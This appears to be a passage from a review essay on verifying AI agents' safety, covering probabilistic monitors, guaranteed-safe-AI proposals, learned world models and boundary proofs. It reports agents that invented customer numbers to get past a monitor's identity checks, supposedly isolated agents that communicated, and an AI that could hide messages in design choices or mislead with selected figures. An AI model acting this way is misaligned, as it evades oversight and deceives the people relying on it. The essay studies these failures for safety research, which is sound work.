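Some entries in the record are guesses, such as a detector's output on whether a text contains personal data. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, compute an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and this bound holds however the detectors' errors are correlated. For example, two detectors might each miss 5% of cases, with a leak occurring only when both miss. If their errors were independent, the probability of a leak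 would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The safe bound is 0.05, because both might miss the same texts. That bound holds only if the 5% miss rate is accurate for the texts the agent handles.

Other rules are too vague to write as a formula. *PolicyGuard* (2026) gives a second language model the written policy, the conversation and the agent's next action, and that model decides whether to block the action. The second model can consider the whole history, but its judgement has no formal guarantee. It may also miss the same things as the agent, because it reads the same conversation and, in the paired tests, came from the same vendor and tier.

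### Coverage and scale

Blocking an agent's unsafe actions does not ensure that it completes its tasks safely. Dantas and colleagues highlight an experiment with simulated customer-service tasks in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as inventing customer numbers to get past identity checks. A number's authenticity is hidden from any monitor that cannot consult the customer database. Of the seven systems that Dantas and colleagues compared, only one dealt with false credentials, and only in part, and coverage of interactions between several agents was no better.

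The experiment used two open models, and nobody has repeated it. Another system, Agent-C, had more success by steering the model towards a permitted action instead of just refusing the forbidden one. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised the share of runs that obeyed the rules from 83.7% to 100%, and task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Writing the rules is also a bottleneck. When GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language on one benchmark, its output was grammatically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the intended meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model produced the intended meaning in 34.2%. These are older models, but a checker would have accepted most of the wrong translations, and any proof based on them would have been about a different task.

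Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very low in certainty, mostly because each claim is based on one or two studies in a narrow setting. They also find that the verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic programming task may take hundreds. Static checks need the whole workflow in advance, and run-time checks cannot assess actions the agent has not yet chosen.

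## Proposals for guarantees in open-ended settings

In an open-ended setting, nobody can list in advance the tasks, tools and situations that an agent will meet. An ideal method would never approve an unsafe plan, never reject a safe one, handle long tasks, preserve the intended meaning of the rules and leave the agent useful. Dantas and colleagues found no method for language-model agents that does all five. Several groups have still proposed ways to obtain guarantees, but each proposal relies on assumptions that hidden state can make false.

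### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In 2024, David Dalrymple and co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides an auditable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. Gross's bridge study has the same structure on a small scale, with an MDP as the world model, a five-percent limit as the specification and a model checker as the verifier.

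To conclude that the real system is safe, an engineer needs four premises:

1. The world model covers everything that affects the specified harms.
2. The specification includes every harm that matters.
3. The verifier accepts only correct proofs.
4. The system affects the world only in ways that the proof covers.

The first premise fails if the model lacks a variable. The second is at risk when a harm depends on something nobody records, such as what a user meant. Hidden state barely affects the third, because a small program can check a written proof line by line. The fourth fails if the system has a channel to the outside that nobody knows about.

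In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from mid-2026, the host Nathan Labenz objects that a world model only moves his uncertainty from the AI to the model. Dalrymple replies that good scientific theories are short and have held up in untried situations, whereas good engineering designs can be incomprehensibly complex. An AI could therefore write an enormous proof about a complex design, as long as the proof rests on scientific assumptions that people can audit. He thinks the audit might take many thousands of scientists, or even hundreds of thousands. The model would only have to support proofs of claims such as "the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%", not predict the weather 15 years ahead.

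This is a good reply about the laws of nature, but a weaker one about the current state of a particular object. Engineers understand the chemistry of corrosion and still can't tell from a bridge's surface how far it has corroded inside. A proof can avoid this problem if its bound holds for every possible hidden state. Dalrymple mentions arguments of this kind, based on the total energy in a system. If a tank contains a known amount of energy, an explosion cannot release more than that, however the energy is distributed. No comparable quantity limits what people might do after reading an agent's email.

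The AI system itself may also have hidden aims. Dalrymple proposes keeping it in a secure container and giving it only problems with a single correct answer. Suppose the task is to design a face mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs would qualify, and the AI could use its choice among them to hide a message. The engineers therefore add perhaps fifty tie-breaking rules, such as "the smoothest shape", until the AI can prove that only one design is best. It can then only supply that design or refuse. Dalrymple estimates, without giving a calculation, that tasks of this kind generate 5 to 12% of GDP.

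### Where the programme stands

Until recently, Dalrymple directed Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway.

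The new director, Nora Ammann, set out the revised plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million intended for the cancelled work now supports open-source tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme instead aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The tools are fully funded, some of the money for applications is still unallocated, and the programme ends in late 2027.

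Dalrymple now thinks the approach is too late to be a main strategy against dangerous superintelligence, because it would need to be ready by now. In 2022, he predicted that it would take five to ten years, and he recalls that the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy expected 30 to 60. He still thinks it is technically feasible but no longer expects rival companies and governments to adopt it together. He therefore changed his plan because of timing and politics, which doesn't settle whether anyone can satisfy the premises. At the time of the interview, the work on world models was still almost entirely theoretical, and engineers had no tool to try.

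### World models that the agent learns

Nobody can write a complete model of a busy warehouse by hand, so some researchers want the agent to learn one. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that existing methods for verifying a policy during training need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need fully known dynamics, or don't scale. Delgrange writes that these assumptions "collapse" in open-ended settings.

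Delgrange's paper is a research agenda rather than a tested system. In the proposed design, the agent learns a compact world model while it trains, and a model checker uses that model to test whether the policy meets its specification. The system also estimates how inaccurate the model's predictions may be in each region. When the safety margin becomes too small, the verifier rejects the latest change to the policy or sends the agent to collect more data.

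One example is a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used, and its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, although forklifts drive there. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified because the model has too little data about it.

This works if the dangerous situations are also the ones with little data, but hidden state can make a situation dangerous even where the robot has plenty of data. Suppose the robot has used the shortcut 1,000 times without an accident, always during the day. If trips were independent and conditions never changed, the risk would be at most about 0.3% per trip, with 95% confidence. But if the forklifts drive there only at night and the robot doesn't observe the time, the first night trip could be far more dangerous, even though the route appears well explored.

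Delgrange also proposes that a language model could write a new world model when the agent meets something unfamiliar. It would write this model as a program for a model checker, then correct any inconsistencies or counterexamples the checker returned. The language model might suggest a variable that the original engineer forgot. However, the checker can only compare the program with its specification. The agent needs observations from the warehouse to find out whether forklifts come at night. Delgrange warns that errors in the learned model or the specification can grow as this loop repeats.

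### Certificates for what an agent has mastered

A more modest aim is to certify only some of an agent's knowledge. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a uniform guarantee over all goals is impossible for any suboptimal agent that is memoryless and deterministic. Whatever shortfall from the best possible success rate an engineer tolerates, the agent's shortfall will be larger on some sufficiently long goal. The paper therefore certifies individual transitions, such as "turning the key opens the door".

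The certificate comes from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose the key works with probability 0.73 per attempt and the agent gets nine attempts. An agent that knows this probability will choose the goal of exactly seven successes over exactly six, because seven is more likely. It will also choose exactly seven over exactly eight. An optimal agent makes both choices only if the probability is between 0.7 and 0.8, so the method estimates the agent's internal value as 0.75. More attempts give a finer estimate. With goals of length 100, the new error bound in a small grid world was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for an earlier theorem by Richens and colleagues.

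Lu and colleagues also tested the method in a maze with 625 cells. The agent found nearly optimal routes when they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

The method requires full observation of the state, and it needs the true transition probability, or a very good estimate, to decide which transitions to certify. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the certificates don't apply in fully unknown worlds without further assumptions. Hidden state also invalidates the choice test. Suppose 73% of locks always open with this key and the rest never do. Nine attempts on one lock then give either nine successes or none, so the agent's choice between exactly seven and exactly eight successes gives no information.

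Even a valid certificate covers only what the agent knows, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will act safely on that knowledge. For example, an agent may know exactly how a door works and still open it at the wrong time.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem by Richens and colleagues to agents that cannot observe the full state or that randomize their actions. If such an agent is nearly optimal on a wide enough range of long goals, an engineer can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment from how it would pursue different goals, and could then verify that model. But the goals must be very long. For a randomized agent that observes the full state and comes within 10% of the best success rate, Cifuentes's formula requires goals with about 8,700 stages to estimate a probability near 0.5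 to within 0.01. Lu and colleagues proved that an imperfect memoryless agent can't stay nearly optimal as goals become arbitrarily long.

### Many possible models instead of one

An engineer who doesn't trust any single model can use a set of models and approve a policy only if it is safe in all of them. Delgrange recommends building on one version of this idea, safe policy improvement, which considers every model that is plausible given the data. It replaces the current policy only if the new one is at least as good in all of these models. This guarantee is relative to the current policy, so if that policy is dangerous, its replacement may be equally dangerous.

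The main premise is that the set contains a correct model. Even a large set may not contain one, as in the example of the vehicle whose hidden brake fault lasts a whole episode. The true probability that three attempts all fail is 0.1, which exceeds an assumed limit of 0.05.

| Models in the set | Highest computed crash probability | Does the policy pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt fails independently with probability 0.1 | 0.001 | yes |
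| The same, with any probability from 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.0034 | yes |
| The same, plus models in which 5–15% of vehicles have a lasting fault | 0.15 | no |
| Every conceivable pattern of failures | 1 | no |

The second set contains infinitely many models, but all of them omit the lasting fault, so the engineer wrongly approves the policy. The third set leads the engineer to correctly reject the policy here, but it would also lead them to reject the same policy on a vehicle whose failures are independent, where the true risk is only 0.001. Logs that include second attempts could distinguish the two vehicles. With the last set, no policy that relies on the brakes can pass.

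An agent that often does new things can end up refusing a very large number of actions. Suppose it may use an action only if the data rule out an accident risk above 0.01 with 95% confidence. If trials are independent and none has led to an accident, each action needs about 300 trials. If a task needs ten different actions and the limit applies to the whole task, each action needs about 3,000. The agent must refuse any action with fewer trials unless the engineer treats it as equivalent to one with enough data. This assumes that no hidden variable makes their risks differ.

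Delgrange notes that current methods for safe policy improvement need a lot of data and don't scale beyond small, discrete problems. Researchers have extended the theory to deep learning, but no practical algorithm yet uses the learned world model to choose actions. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to support both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty about which probabilities are correct. Such tools would make it easier to write down a set of models, but someone would still have to decide what to leave out of it.

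### Guarantees about a boundary

The proposals so far all need a model of the world in which the agent acts. A boundary guarantee needs only a model of the permissions or barriers between the agent and the things it could damage. Suppose an agent has read-only access to a customer database, and an engineer proves that no sequence of requests with this access can change a record. This bound holds for all policies, so it doesn't depend on the agent's memory, instructions or motives. ProbGuard, by contrast, needs enough data about how the agent behaves.

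The proof requires a complete model of the boundary. If the agent may use a reporting tool that has permission to edit the database, it can change records in a way the model omits. If a colleague later widens the agent's permissions, the old proof no longer applies. The engineer therefore still has to look for hidden state, but only in the boundary. People can design a boundary small enough to list every part of it, which they can't do for a city street.

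Evidence suggests that formal verification works for carefully built software. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme that used verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. These components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. In 2025, ARIA's leading idea for demonstrating its own tools was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

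Isolation can also fail in practice. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluator METR found that agents assumed to be isolated had been communicating. A proof that considers each agent separately doesn't cover what several can do together. Dalrymple calls containment the easy part of his proposal but concedes that current technology can't reach the highest of the five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. He expects this to change within a few years.

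Security experts seem to favour boundaries over formal verification. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank areas of work. Permission frameworks for agents came third in importance, and formal verification of security properties came ninth. The ranking records opinions about priorities and doesn't measure what works. Some of the paper's authors, including a co-founder of a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, also have a commercial interest in the results.

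A boundary cannot prevent harm through a channel it permits. An agent with permission to email customers can send them false information without breaking any access rule.

### The debate over scaling

Labenz accepts that engineers can prove that one cloud customer's program cannot affect another's, but he doubts that combining many such proofs would make society as a whole safe. Dalrymple replies that cyberattacks are currently the main threat from rogue AI and that defenders can, in principle, block them completely. For physical threats, he suggests proving that a machine can do only one useful thing. To protect people from an engineered virus, for example, engineers could verify that an automated factory makes only masks and then build many such factories, without having to prove that any particular genetic sequence is harmless. This is a plausible way to get protection from narrow proofs,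 but it replaces a general agent with specialised machines.

Other people and agents also adapt to a policy, so probabilities measured before deployment may change afterwards. Suppose a filter misses 1% of fraudulent messages in old data. A fraudster who finds a message that gets through can send it repeatedly, and the filter will miss every copy. An engineer can avoid estimating such behaviour by assuming that other agents might do anything. Boundary proofs do this by covering every sequence of requests. For a self-driving car, the same assumption would be far too cautious, because another driver could always choose to cause a collision.

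In long tasks, a small permitted risk at every step leaves almost no guarantee after thousands of steps, as with the interval shield. Defenders can instead prove an invariant, a property that no possible step can break. For example, if no request can edit the database, that remains true after a million requests, provided the boundary has not changed. Delgrange proposes planning only as far ahead as the model is reliable and then checking again. This reduces the error in each plan but doesn't by itself limit the total risk over all plans.

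Deception is harder still, because a formal rule must refer to something a checker can observe. A rule can require every figure in an agent's report to match the company's accounts, but the agent could still mislead readers by choosing only the favourable figures. Whether that counts as deception depends on the agent's intent and the readers' resulting beliefs, which are both hidden. Dalrymple limits his proposal to uses in which people can reliably audit the definition of a hazard, which excludes most conversation and advice. Ammann's programme includes research on how affected groups could agree on specifications, but an agreed definition would still need observable evidence. Dantas and colleagues consider translating requirements into formal rules without changing their meaning to be one of the field's most important open problems.

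### What cheaper proofs change

AI has made difficult proofs much easier to obtain. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic calculations that had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic released the first proof and OpenAI released another, each with a version for the proof checker Lean. Lean checks every step, so users don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

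The same ability could remove a major obstacle to verified software. Ammann notes that the work needed for a proof has historically grown too quickly with the size of the system. If AI does this work, engineers could verify far larger programs and update the proofs whenever the code changes.

A proof of VP ≠ VNP settles the matter because the statement is about mathematical objects. A proof that a car's brakes are safe also depends on whether the model describes the car. If the model omits the lasting fault, the bound is false for the real car, however easily an AI proved it. Ammann similarly writes that as proving scales up, people must place more of their trust in the specifications and assumptions. Her programme therefore funds tools that help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare new observations with the model.

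Proofs that can be produced quickly can indirectly help engineers check a model's assumptions. An engineer who suspects a lasting brake fault, a correlation between sensors or an extra permission can add it to the model and ask for a new proof. If the proof fails, the assumption that the problem is absent needs testing on the real system. When each proof took months, few teams could check dozens of alternatives this way. The method still covers only the alternatives that a person or an AI has proposed.

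Better AI also cannot write a program that approximates the highest risk in every POMDP, because mathematicians have proved that no such program exists. But it may find proofs for many individual models that current tools cannot solve.
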